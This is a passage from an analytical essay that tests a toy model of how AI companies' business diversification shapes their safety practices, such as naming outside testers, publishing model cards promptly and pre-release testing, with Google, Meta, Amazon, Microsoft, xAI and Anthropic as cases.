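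The theory predicts that a conglomerate with little at stake won't delay a launch for outside tests, but this is harder to assess. Google is not known to have postponed any model for this reason, which fits the prediction. However, outsiders did test Gemini 3 before its release, because Google gave them an earlier version of the model. Sharing an earlier version costs far less than holding back a finished product, and it allows outside testing without a delay.

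Naming testers is the one practice that clearly doesn't fit the theory. It looks easy, and even the conglomerate in the toy model does it, but Google named no testers until August 2025. It then left the names out of the Gemini 3 Pro report and most of its later model cards.

One possible explanation is that naming testers has a bigger downside for Google than it seems to, for instance because its lawyers worry that a named tester will contradict the company in public. But Google had given some of the names elsewhere, so naming those testers cannot have had a very big downside.

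A more convincing explanation is that Google saw little benefit in putting the names in a model card. In the toy model, naming stops being worthwhile once its chance of averting the loss falls below one in six, only slightly less than the assumed one in five. Naming also adds less if another concession has already calmed some of the critics. If publishing the model card promptly calms half of them, the benefit of adding names drops from 0.06 to 0.03, less than the cost of 0.05.

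This explanation also fits the timing. When TIME was about to publish a story about the letter, giving the names could still affect the coverage, so the company had more reason to give them. Once the story was out, few people were checking whether the next model card listed them.

This explanation is so flexible that it could fit almost any record. If Google had named its testers in every card and published the cards late, a slightly different p for each concession would have explained that too. The theory would be more useful if it correctly predicted something. For instance, it implies that Google will start naming testers in its model cards when large Cloud customers or regulators ask for the names, and not before. If Google named them without being asked, that would be evidence that its own researchers influenced the decision.

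### Do other large companies fit?

Meta is as large a target as Google but much less diversified, since advertising brings in nearly all its revenue. Very little of that revenue depends on a reputation for AI safety, so dilution predicts that Meta would ignore its critics. Its thin model card for Llama 4 and its refusal to sign the European code fit this prediction, but its long report on Muse Spark a year later does not. Meta still depended on advertising then, so its business mix cannot explain why it began to publish so much more.

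Amazon and Microsoft resemble Alphabet more closely, because both combine a large cloud business with other businesses. But they have relied heavily on other developers' models. Microsoft built its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models, and Amazon sells access to Anthropic's. When such a model lacks a safety report, critics tend to blame the developer, so the company selling it has less at stake.

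Amazon makes its own models and has published safety results for at least one of them without pressure from a campaign like PauseAI's. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of whether that model could help with weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research, and concludes that it was safe to release. So a diversified company can publish this kind of evidence without a public dispute, perhaps because its cloud customers expect it. Microsoft is a poorer test because it only began releasing its own large general-purpose models in August 2025.

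Focused developers don't behave alike either. xAI depended far more on AI than Google did, so the toy model predicts that it would have conceded more. Instead, it published its Grok 4 card six weeks late and got a D in both 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, while Anthropic, which also depends heavily on AI, came first with a C+. The two companies' customers, employees and investors probably differ in how much they would punish a lapse in safety, which a table of revenue by business doesn't measure.
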